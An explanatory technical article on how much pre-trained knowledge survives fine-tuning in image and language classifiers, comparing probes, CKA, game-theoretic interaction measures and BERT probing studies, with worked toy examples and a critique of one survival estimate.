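# How Much Pre-trained Knowledge Survives Fine-tuning in Image and Language Classifiers

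## What fine-tuning changes, and four ways to ask what survived

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image and text classifiers are neural networks, and engineers usually train them in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns from a large general dataset, such as the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet or a few billion words of books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset for one specific job, called the downstream task, such as telling 200 bird species apart or sorting film reviews into positive and negative. A fine-tuned network usually learns this task faster and ends up more accurate than one that starts from random values.

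Full fine-tuning updates every weight (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and nothing in the procedure protects what pre-training put there. Two studies of how much survives measured different things, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) concluded that a fine-tuned language model keeps most of its linguistic information. In *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024) found that classifiers discard more than twice as much pre-trained knowledge as they preserve.

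### Backbone and head

A classifier can be divided into two parts. The backbone is everything before the last layer, and it turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation. The head is the last layer, which has one row of weights per class. It multiplies the representation by each row to get a score for that class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

The head is tied to one list of classes. A head with a row for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can't be used for 200 bird species, so engineers discard it before fine-tuning. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual recipe, which is to remove the pre-trained head and attach a new layer of size *D* × *K*, filled with zeros, where *D* is the length of the representation and *K* is the number of downstream classes. If *D* is 768 and *K* is 200, the new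 head has 153,600 weights, on top of a backbone with 86 million. Nearly everything that could survive fine-tuning is therefore in the backbone.

An engineer can also freeze the backbone, keeping its weights fixed while only the new layers learn. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) compared the two options in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* They split ImageNet's classes at random into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on one half. They then copied its first few layers into a new network and trained that network on the other half, once with the copied layers frozen and once with every layer free to change. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly when frozen, and later layers did worse. With every layer free to change, the new networks beat networks trained only on the second half by 1.6 percentage points on average, even after 450,000 further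 training steps. Control networks that trained just as long on the second half alone did not improve in the same way, so extra training time does not explain the gain. Something from pre-training therefore survives fine-tuning, though we can learn little from a 1.6-point gain about what survives or how much.

### Three kinds of network

Most of the experiments on this question use one of three designs.

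A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to the outputs of earlier ones and so respond to larger, more complicated patterns. First-layer filters nearly always detect edges and blobs of colour after training, whatever the training images were, while the last layers depend heavily on the task.

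A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. In every layer, a step called attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others. An additional vector, the class token, doesn't correspond to any patch, and its final state is used as the representation. This design builds in far fewer assumptions about images than a convolutional network does. A new vision transformer has no information about which patches are neighbours and has to learn all spatial relations from data, so it needs a lot of pre-training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformers scored a few points below comparable convolutional networks when pre-trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat the best ones when pre-trained on 14 million to 300 million images.

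BERT is a transformer for text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pre-trained it on about 3.3 billion words. They picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to fill in the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. To fine-tune it for classification, they added a single output layer and updated all the weights for three passes over the data. The smaller of their two main models has 110 million weights, and the output layer adds 1,536 for a two-class task.

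### Catastrophic forgetting

The worry that new training destroys old learning goes back to connectionist research, which used neural networks to model human memory. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the addition facts involving one, then those involving two. After a single round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones. Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in models of recognition memory the following year. This sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by new training became known as catastrophic forgetting.

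That definition is about abilities, and a network may lose an ability because the information behind it is gone, or because the information remains in a form that the last layer can no longer turn into the right answer. Researchers have at least four different tests for what is left, and papers tend to report the result of any of them as how much "survived".

### Does the old output still work?

The most direct test is to put the old head back on the fine-tuned backbone and measure accuracy on the old task. The equivalent for a language model is to ask it the old questions again. Of the four tests, this one comes closest to measuring what a user would notice.

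It is also strict, because the old head relies on every number in the representation staying in its old place. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) gives the example of a network whose representation keeps all its numbers but in a shuffled order, so the old head fails completely even though the representation is as useful as before.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, pre-trained a transformer on invented biographies and fine-tuned it on the biographies of new people. When the new facts resembled only some of the old ones, recall of the other old facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training on the new facts continued. The old facts never reappeared in the data, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that was still stored during the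 collapse.

### Can a new linear probe still read the information?

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on frozen representations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the term and compared probes to thermometers placed at different points in a network. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, collects the representation *h* of each, and fits

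$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only *W* and *b* learn, and the network itself does not change. If the probe then does well on fresh inputs, the property is decodable from that layer. The labels can be the network's own classes or anything else, such as whether a word is a noun.

Probes are usually linear because the head is linear too, so a linear probe tests whether a layer's information is in a form that a head could use, not just whether it is present. No layer can contain more information about the input than the raw pixels do, yet when Alain and Bengio put probes along a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the error fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% at the last block. The network had gradually put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. If fine-tuning scrambles that form, a linear probe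 will show a loss even where a more powerful classifier could still get the answer.

To measure survival, researchers fit one probe on the old task before fine-tuning and another after it. *Probing Representation Forgetting* calls the drop in accuracy from the first probe to the second "representation forgetting."

Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small untrained network for handwritten digits, and its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. High probe accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about pre-training unless we know how a random network scores. The probe may also have memorised its training examples. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control for this, in which researchers fit the same probe to randomly assigned labels and subtract the result from the original score. Linear probes tend to score better after this subtraction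 than more complex ones.

Probes have a deeper limit that bears directly on the dispute about fine-tuning: they show that information is available but give no evidence that the network uses it. Belinkov and two colleagues trained networks on data in which some linguistic property never varied, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same point about information left over from earlier processing, which later layers may never use.

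### Is the geometry of the representations the same?

One can also skip the labels and compare the two sets of representations directly. The usual score is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose. Run the same inputs through the pre-trained and the fine-tuned network. Write the representations as two matrices *X* and *Y*, with one row per input, and subtract from every column its mean. Linear CKA is then

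$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the norm with the subscript *F* means: square every entry of the matrix, add them up and take the root.

The numerator is the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in *X* times their dot product in *Y*. The dot product in *X* measures how similar the two inputs are in the pre-trained network. CKA is therefore high when inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1.

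Rotating a representation or multiplying all of it by one number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. A measure unaffected by every invertible linear change would give the same score to any two representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided that the inputs' representations are linearly independent. Some layers in convolutional networks are that wide.

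### Does the network still use the same patterns?

The remaining test identifies which parts of the input, or which internal features, affect the output. A feature here is a pattern that the network encodes, usually as a direction in the representation. This test requires intervention. The researcher masks two words of a sentence or a patch of an image, records how much the score changes, and compares the result for the pre-trained network with the result for the fine-tuned one. Jiang and colleagues used this method, whereas Merchant and colleagues relied mainly on probes.

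### Four points in a plane

A toy example shows how much the results of these tests can differ. Suppose a representation has two numbers and a dataset has four inputs, which the pre-trained network places at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The class is the sign of the first coordinate, and the head outputs that sign, so it classifies all four inputs correctly.

Suppose that fine-tuning rotates the representation by 90 degrees, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The inputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) move to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the old head now misclassifies both. It still classifies the other two correctly, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. But the number that determines the class is now in second position, and a new probe that puts its weight there scores 100%. The matrices *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y* both have 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has norm √32. The numerator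 and denominator of CKA are therefore both 32, and CKA is exactly 1.

Suppose instead that fine-tuning sets the second coordinate to zero. The old head never used that coordinate, so it still scores 100%. But (1, 1) and (1, −1) are now the same point, so no probe can predict the sign of the second coordinate better than chance. CKA is 16 / (√32 × 4) ≈ 0.71.

A researcher who checked only the old head would report catastrophic forgetting in the rotated network and full survival in the other, while one who fitted probes for both coordinates would report the reverse.

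Fine-tuning can also leave the backbone unchanged and give the network a new head for a downstream task whose label is the sign of the *second* coordinate. Every measurement on the backbone then gives a perfect score, and the old head would still score 100% if reattached, but the network's answers now depend entirely on a coordinate that had no influence on them before. Or fine-tuning can multiply the second coordinate by ten. This loses no information, but CKA still falls to 0.71, the same to two decimals as when the coordinate disappears.

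| Change | Old head | Probe for first coordinate | Probe for second coordinate | CKA | Output depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate by 90° (old head kept) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 1 | second coordinate |
| Erase second coordinate (old head kept) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0.71 | first coordinate |
| Stretch second coordinate tenfold (old head kept) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.71 | first coordinate |
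| Leave backbone alone, attach new head | 100% if put back | 100% | 100% | 1 | second coordinate |

CKA can also stay high when information is lost, because it gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most. If the second coordinate had been ±0.1 instead of ±1, erasing it would have left CKA above 0.9999.

CKA works better in practice than this example might suggest. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, in 48 runs with different settings. Runs that stayed more similar to the pre-trained model by CKA also tended to keep more accuracy on a different task, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Real fine-tuning probably does not stretch or rotate representations in arbitrary ways, so a low CKA usually goes with a real loss. However, this correlation comes from one family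 of models, and a single CKA value still can't be read as a percentage of knowledge kept.

A single CKA value is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) tested methods for removing one class from a trained image classifier by comparing the results with networks trained from scratch without that class. One method, SCRUB, cut accuracy on the unwanted class to 0% and kept 99% on the others, just like a network that had never seen the class. But on images of that class, its representations had a CKA of only 0.52 with those of the retrained networks. The original classifier scored 0.58, and even another network retrained without the class, with a different random seed, reached only 0.80.

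## Decision patterns in six image and language classifiers: preserved, discarded and new

Jiang and colleagues measured the strength of the patterns behind the answers of six networks, four for images and two for text. They found that fine-tuning discarded more than twice as much of this strength as it preserved, so less than a third of the original survived. That share doesn't establish that fine-tuning destroys most of what pre-training taught, because it depends heavily on what counts as a pattern and which network counts as the pre-trained one, and two networks with nothing in common could score nearly as high.

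### Measuring a pattern

An interaction is the part of a classifier's score that appears only when a whole group of input parts is present, after subtracting what the smaller groups within it contribute. For example, in the sentence "my aunt has a green thumb", "green" and "thumb" are each weak evidence that the sentence is about gardening, but together they are strong evidence.

Researchers measure interactions by masking, or replacing a word with a neutral placeholder or an image patch with an average value. The score *v* is usually the log odds of the correct class, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to that class. It is 0 when *p* is 50% and about 2.2 when *p* is 90%.

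Suppose the gardening classifier scores −1.0 with every word masked, −0.6 with only "green" visible, −0.9 with only "thumb" visible and 1.5 with both visible. "Green" adds 0.4 on its own and "thumb" adds 0.1, so if the two words acted independently, the score with both visible would be −0.5. The actual score is 1.5, so the interaction between them is 2.0.

The general formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963 to analyse what a coalition of players gains by cooperating:

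$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

Here *S* is a group of input parts, |*S*| is the number of parts in it, called the interaction's order, and *x* with subscript *T* is the input with everything outside *T* masked. For a pair, the interaction is the score with both parts visible, minus the two scores with one part visible, plus the score with everything masked. For a group of three, it is the score with all three parts visible, minus the scores for the three pairs, plus the scores for the three single parts, minus the score with everything masked. The strength of an interaction is its absolute value. A positive interaction pushes the network towards the correct class, and a negative one pushes it away.

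### Do a few interactions explain the output?

An input with ten parts has 1,023 groups of parts, each with its own interaction. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) states a theorem that the score on any masked version of the input equals the score on the fully masked input plus the sum of the interactions among the visible parts. In the gardening example, −1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 2.0 gives the score of 1.5.

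The theorem is true of every function, including a network with random weights, so it isn't good evidence that networks work by detecting interactions. The formula just converts 1,024 scores into 1,024 other numbers, which anyone can convert back. Li and Zhang (2023) raised this objection to their own research programme in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, asking whether an interaction might be "just a mathematical transformation" with no meaning for the network.

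The substantive claim is that a small number of interactions account for nearly all of the network's output. Ren and colleagues proved this for networks that meet three conditions: they have no interactions above some fixed order, their average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and their confidence does not collapse when part of the input is missing. These conditions are plausible for a good classifier, though ruling out high-order interactions assumes part of the conclusion. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) gives a newer proof that allows high-order interactions and requires only that average confidence rise steadily and smoothly as more of the input becomes visible.

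The measurements agree with the theory. Li and Zhang called an interaction salient if it had more than 5% of the strength of the strongest one for the same input, and found only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. Zhang and colleagues tested image networks, language models and a network for 3D shapes, using nine or ten input parts each. They also allowed OR interactions, which switch on when at least one part of a group is visible. Of the one or two thousand possible interactions, an average of 10.2 to 79.1 were salient, depending on the model. The 100 strongest reproduced the outputs on all the masked inputs almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.997. The fitting procedure searches for the sparsest description within a small error, but it can find a short description only if one exists.

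Sparsity doesn't show that the patterns mean anything, so Li and Zhang also tested whether they recur. For a given class, a list of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the strong ones in each individual input. The same interaction usually pushed the score in the same direction on different inputs. They also found cases where this failed, as expected. When they put wrong labels on part of a dataset or added noise to the inputs, the interactions recurred less and less across examples. When they coloured every bird blue and every background red, networks mostly stopped combining image regions, because colour alone was enough. In all these cases the interactions still added up exactly to the output, as they must, so the evidence that they mean something is their recurrence.

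Interactions are therefore a reasonable way to describe what a network's answer depends on. The few strong ones seem to be properties of the network and its task. The weak ones are far more numerous and nobody has shown that they mean much, which will matter when we discuss how Jiang and colleagues averaged.

### Which two networks Jiang and colleagues compared

The pre-trained network's original head has no output for a downstream class such as "Laysan albatross", so it has no interactions for that class to compare. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe for the downstream classes on the pre-trained backbone and compared the resulting network's interactions with those of the fully fine-tuned network.

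Both sides of the comparison are thus bird classifiers, or film-review classifiers. If the pre-trained backbone encodes a feature for lorry wheels, a linear bird classifier will make little use of it, and the feature will hardly appear on the pre-trained side. Fine-tuning could then erase the feature without adding to the discarded total. So "pre-trained knowledge" here means the patterns that a linear classifier would use for the new task with the backbone unchanged, which is much less than everything the network learned in pre-training.

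The definitions take one interaction at a time:

- If it has the same sign in both networks, the smaller of its two strengths counts as preserved. If the signs differ, nothing is preserved.
- Whatever remains of its pre-trained strength counts as discarded.
- Whatever remains of its fine-tuned strength counts as new.

Take three interactions with values 0.9, −0.6 and 0.5 in the pre-trained network and 0.4, −0.8 and −0.3 in the fine-tuned one.

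| Interaction | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Preserved | Discarded | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Total strength | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Preserved and discarded strength always add up to the pre-trained total, and preserved and new strength add up to the fine-tuned total. In this example, half of the pre-trained strength is preserved. Jiang and colleagues then averaged the results over inputs and over all groups of each size, from single parts to the largest groups.

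### What they found

The four image networks were two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, ViT-Small and ViT-Base. Their datasets were CUB-200-2011 (photographs of 200 bird species), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and Stanford Cars. The two language networks, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller network trained to imitate BERT), classified film-review sentences from SST-2 as positive or negative.

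The six networks gave similar results. Discarded strength was more than twice preserved strength, and fine-tuning added a large amount of new strength. Each network discarded more of its complex interactions, those among many input parts, than of its simple ones, and much of the new strength also came from complex interactions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that complex patterns from pre-training, such as memorised backgrounds, don't help separate the new classes, so fine-tuning replaces them with complex patterns that do.

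Jiang and colleagues argue that pre-training helps because the small preserved part is valuable. To test this, they trained the same six architectures from random weights on the downstream tasks alone. For each interaction, they then calculated what share of its preserved strength the new network had acquired with the same sign. The average share ranged from 13% to 45% across the six networks. They take this as evidence that a small dataset can't teach most of the preserved patterns, so the fine-tuned network could hardly have learned them without pre-training.

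They also used interactions to explain why fine-tuning is quick. After each pass over the training data, they compared a network's interactions with those it would have at the end of training. Their score, a Jaccard similarity, is preserved strength divided by the sum of preserved, discarded and new strength, so the table above would give 1.0/2.5, or 40%. For fine-tuned networks, the score rose steeply at first and then levelled off. For networks trained from scratch, it usually rose slowly and unevenly, and sped up only later. Both curves must end at 100% whatever the network learns, so they are evidence about the speed and directness of learning but not its quality.

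### Discarded patterns may still be in the network

The results of *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) show why the word "discarded" can mislead by suggesting that something has gone. Xu Cheng, who also co-wrote the fine-tuning study, had already used nearly the same method with colleagues to compare the layers of a single network. They trained a linear classifier on each layer of a finished network and extracted each classifier's salient interactions. They then compared every layer with the last one and divided the interactions' strength into a part that both layers shared, a part found only in the earlier layer, which they called forgotten, and a part found only in the last layer.

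In most of the networks, the early and middle layers acquired most of the interactions that the final layer would use, along with many that it would not, which later layers then removed. In BERT and DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, for example, the lowest layers had almost none of the final interactions. The middle layers built them up together with many redundant ones, and the top layers removed the redundant ones, which were mainly complex. In ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, the later layers did almost nothing except remove complex interactions. VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 was an exception, as it built up its final interactions gradually and had few extra ones to remove.

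Cheng and colleagues call a pattern forgotten when a linear classifier at an earlier layer uses it and one at a later layer doesn't. The weights don't change as an input moves from layer 8 to layer 12, and layer 8 still holds its information. Jiang and colleagues' discarded strength means the same thing, with a fine-tuned network in place of the later layer. This measure doesn't distinguish patterns that fine-tuning erased from patterns that the new head doesn't use, so a probe on the fine-tuned backbone might still find a discarded pattern easily.

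### How much two unrelated networks would share

We need to know what the same measure would give for two unrelated networks before we can judge whether a preserved share of under a third is low.

If every interaction in both networks were a random draw from the same bell curve centred on zero, half of the interactions would have opposite signs and preserve nothing. In the other half, the smaller of the two strengths would average 59% of the typical strength. The measure would then give 29% preserved and 71% discarded, a ratio of about 2.4, so "more than twice" would also be correct for random interactions.

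The strengths of real interactions don't follow a bell curve. If most of the strength is in a few dozen interactions out of a thousand, two unrelated networks will seldom have the same strong interactions, so chance agreement will be close to zero. When Li and Zhang checked this, two random selections of interactions usually overlapped by less than 5%. It therefore matters how much of the total strength is in the few strong interactions rather than the many weak ones.

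In a hypothetical network with 40 strong interactions averaging 1 in strength and 983 weak ones averaging 0.02, the weak ones hold a third of the total strength. If fine-tuning left every strong interaction unchanged and shuffled the weak ones at random, the measured share preserved would be about 77%. Weak interactions could therefore account for part of the reported loss in a network like this, but nowhere near all of it. They would have to hold most of the total strength to bring the preserved share below a third on their own.

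Measurement error may well distort the complex interactions. An interaction of order 10 adds and subtracts 1,024 separate scores. If each score carried a small independent error, the error in the interaction would be 32 times as large as the error in one score, compared with twice as large for a pair. Errors on similar masked inputs are probably correlated, which reduces the problem, but Cheng and colleagues found that small noise in the output can change interactions significantly. To get cleaner interactions, they let each score shift by up to 4% of the output range, and varying this limit between 3% and 5% made almost no difference. They also added slight random noise to the inputs and found that simple interactions were more stable than complex ones. So when Jiang and colleagues find that complex patterns disappear first, the cause may be that complex patterns are hard to measure consistently.

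The experiment with networks trained from scratch is more vulnerable to this problem. Its 13% to 45% is by definition an average of percentages over all groups of input parts, so a negligible interaction counts as much as a dominant one. With 1,023 groups and at most 80 or so salient ones, more than 90% of the interactions in the average are noise under the theory. Every interaction whose sign flipped in fine-tuning also scores zero, because it had no preserved strength to learn. In the table above, a network trained from scratch that ended up identical to the fine-tuned one would get 100% for A, 100% for B and 0% for C, or 67% overall. If the interactions of all three networks were unrelated draws from one bell curve, the average would be about 21%, well inside the reported range. Pre-trained networks usually beat networks trained from scratch, so something useful must survive, but this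 experiment is weak evidence about how much of it a network could have learned without pre-training.

To calibrate the main figure directly, one could fine-tune the same network twice with different random seeds and measure how much of one copy's interaction strength the other preserves. In the nearest published comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on each half of Tiny-ImageNet's training images. The first network shared 42.7% of its positive interaction strength and 31.6% of its negative strength with the second. The shared portion fell from more than 70% for single-part interactions to 32.75% for interactions of order 6.

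These two networks had the same architecture and the same classes, yet agreed on well under half. Zhang and colleagues' count was also more generous. It included only salient interactions, and when both networks had one with the same sign, it used the full strength from the first network, whereas Jiang and colleagues would have used the smaller of the two strengths. Under the stricter rule, the two VGG-16s would probably have scored lower, perhaps under a third as well. The comparison is loose, since these networks were trained on different images and had no pre-training. But it suggests that fine-tuning leaves a network about as similar to its starting point, by this measure, as two networks that learned the same task separately are to each other. That would be a substantial change, though it is far from showing that the network has lost two-thirds of its knowledge.

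Some networks agree more than this. Li and Zhang trained pairs of networks on small tasks, with different starting weights or different architectures, and between 50% and 95% of the salient interactions of one also appeared in the other. The share rose as they restricted the comparison to stronger interactions. Cheng and colleagues likewise found more agreement on simple interactions than on complex ones, in image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in three language models fine-tuned on SST-2. Jiang and colleagues' result would be easier to trust if they had reported preserved strength for the strongest interactions alone, and I would expect that figure to be higher.

 

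### Masked inputs, small samples and confidence

All of these numbers come from inputs that networks don't receive in ordinary use, such as sentences with half their words replaced by placeholders. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge 2022 research showing that masking can bias a network, making its errors depend more on the masked areas than on what remains visible. Fine-tuning could change how a network reacts to grey squares without changing how it classifies real photographs, and the measure would count this as patterns lost and gained.

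The formula makes this worse because it uses the score of the fully masked input to compute every interaction. If fine-tuning raised that one score by 0.1 and changed nothing else, all 1,023 interactions of a ten-part input would move by 0.1, up for groups with an even number of parts and down for the rest. This would barely affect the strong interactions, but many of the weak ones would change sign.

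The group answered the masking objection with a method for learning better placeholder values. Cheng and colleagues describe this method, but their own experiments used the conventional placeholders, the average value for images and a special mask token for text. Zhang and colleagues instead masked image networks by overwriting blocks of an early layer's output. Percentages from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable, even where the formula is the same.

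Computing every interaction takes one run of the network for each way of masking the input's parts, so the number of runs doubles with each extra part. Ten parts need 1,024 runs and twelve need 4,096. A vision transformer that cuts a photograph into 196 patches would need about 10⁵⁹. Researchers therefore choose a few parts and ignore interactions among the others. For CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues used 30 images and picked 12 small patches at random from the centre of each, covering 19% of its area. For SST-2, they used 50 sentences of ten words each. Samples this small can show a large, consistent difference between networks, but percentages estimated from them are imprecise.

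The network's confidence also affects these measurements. In a two-class network such as a film-review classifier, halving all the weights and biases in the head halves the log odds of every input, and with them every interaction. The predictions don't change, but under Jiang and colleagues' definitions 50% of the strength would count as discarded. Doubling the weights and biases instead would count 100% of the strength as preserved and add an equal amount of new strength, although the network has learned nothing. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem in their layer study by dividing each interaction by the average distance between the network's scores on full and on fully masked inputs.

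This flaw probably didn't cause the low survival figure. Full fine-tuning can fit the training data more closely than a linear classifier on a frozen backbone, so it usually makes a network more confident. Higher confidence pushes preserved strength up towards its limit and inflates new strength. If anything, differences in confidence would have hidden some of the loss. They give more reason to doubt the large amount of new strength that Jiang and colleagues report.

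### How far interactions can stand for knowledge

A more general criticism of explanations that researchers fit to a trained network is that a simple model can match the network's outputs without working in the same way. Interactions only partly avoid this problem. They match the outputs on every masked version of an input, which is a far harder test than matching one prediction, and the strong ones recur across inputs and networks, but they still match only outputs. Zhang and colleagues say that interactions are one possible description among others and are "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network. Li and Zhang concluded that it is still hard to call them an essential explanation.

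Most of the evidence in their favour also comes from one research group. Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the corresponding author of all four supporting studies described here. That is no reason to think the results are wrong, and the group has published its own objections and failed cases, but other researchers may find weaknesses it has missed.

Jiang and colleagues use a probe to measure the pre-trained network and, as with any probe, it may find patterns that the network itself doesn't use. Cheng and colleagues answer that they want to study this gap, because it exposes the redundant patterns that later layers remove. That answer works for comparing layers. In fine-tuning, however, some of the "pre-trained" strength may belong to patterns that the pre-trained network never relied on, and that came into use only when someone trained a bird classifier on top of it.

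Wen et al. (2025), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models Using Game-Theoretic Interactions*, later used interactions to explain why LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds small updates to frozen weights, has effects specific to the task it trains on. Researchers can also count patterns inside the network instead of in its input, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a representation. This may give quite a different survival figure for the same pair of networks.

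## Grammar and meaning inside BERT after fine-tuning

A classifier can stop relying on a pattern even though its representation still contains the underlying information. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, the model lost most of its interaction strength. Yet Merchant and colleagues found, for three downstream tasks, that probes could recover nearly as much grammar from BERT after fine-tuning as before. Later studies found much bigger losses in the top layers, especially after long training and in models other than BERT. It is also doubtful that fine-tuned models use much of the grammar that survives.

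### Eight probes, before and after

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of the 12-layer BERT on three tasks. For MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs, the model classifies whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. For SQuAD, it marks the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question. For dependency parsing, it identifies the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. Only the MNLI model classifies whole inputs, so it is the closest to an ordinary text classifier.

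They then froze each model and trained edge probes on it. An edge probe predicts a label for one or two words or phrases in a sentence. Given "the committee" and "approved", for instance, it might have to predict that the committee did the approving. Edge probes are small neural networks, so they can extract some information that a linear probe would miss.

The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 100 and penalise both wrong and missed labels. The first column of numbers shows pre-trained BERT's score, and the other columns show differences from it.

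| What the probe predicts | Pre-trained BERT | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 95.45 | −18.19 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Type of named entity | 96.19 | −9.97 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.62 |
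| Who did what to whom | 92.87 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 95.72 | −6.15 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
| Properties of a participant, such as acting on purpose | 84.61 | −12.21 | −0.67 | −0.40 | −1.17 |
| Relation between two nouns, such as cause and effect | 79.50 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Most drops were below 2 points and none reached 3, while a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points lower than the pre-trained one. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed changes these scores by about 0.7 points, so many of the drops could be noise. But 21 of the 24 changes are negative, which suggests a small real loss.

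The random network gives an estimate of how much of the benefit of pre-training survived. Pre-training added 13.61 points on part of speech, and fine-tuning on MNLI removed 0.17 of them, or about 1%. Fine-tuning removed less than a tenth of the benefit in 18 of the 24 comparisons, counting the three gains as no loss. The largest losses, about a fifth each, were on the "who did what to whom" probe after SQuAD and the "same thing" probe after parsing.

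The losses look larger when expressed as error rates. The probe mislabelled the part of speech of about 2.5 words in 100 with pre-trained BERT's representations, and 4 in 100 after BERT was fine-tuned on SQuAD. That is 60% more errors, although almost every label was still right. Fine-tuning on MNLI barely changed the error rate.

### Does the whole parse tree survive?

Edge probes test one label at a time. Merchant and colleagues also used a structural probe, which tests whether the distances between word representations match the distances between words in a parse tree. In "the cat chased two mice", "chased" is at the top of the tree, "cat" and "mice" hang from it, and "the" and "two" hang from their nouns. The path from "cat" to "mice" therefore has two steps and the path from "the" to "two" has four. The probe learns one matrix *B* that makes the following quantity as close as possible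 to the number of steps between words *i* and *j*:

$$d(i,j) = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Here *h* is a word's representation. A second version of the probe drops the subtraction and predicts each word's distance from the top of the tree. Since *B* can only stretch, rotate and drop directions, the probe has little capacity to compute the grammar itself.

After BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI or SQuAD, the structural probe lost a little accuracy, mainly in the final layer. The loss was larger when Merchant and colleagues rebuilt the tree from the predicted distances than when they only checked whether the distances were roughly in order. This makes sense because a slight error in a distance can attach a word to the wrong neighbour. Fine-tuning on parsing improved the probe's results from about layer 5 upwards.

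### Where in the network the change happens

Probes detect changes only in the properties their labels cover. To look for changes of any kind, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare patterns of brain activity. They ran the same text through the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks and picked 5,000 word pieces. Within each network, they computed the cosine similarity between the representations of every pair, which gives about 12.5 million numbers per network. The RSA score is the correlation between the two networks' sets of similarities.

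Like CKA, RSA compares the relations between inputs rather than the representations themselves, so rotating a representation does not change the result. But RSA can pick up quirks of a single training run, so Merchant and colleagues pre-trained BERT from scratch three times and averaged the results.

On Wikipedia sentences, the layers nearest the input barely changed for any task. The MNLI model changed least, with a similarity of 0.84 to the pre-trained network in its second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply. The parsing model started to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

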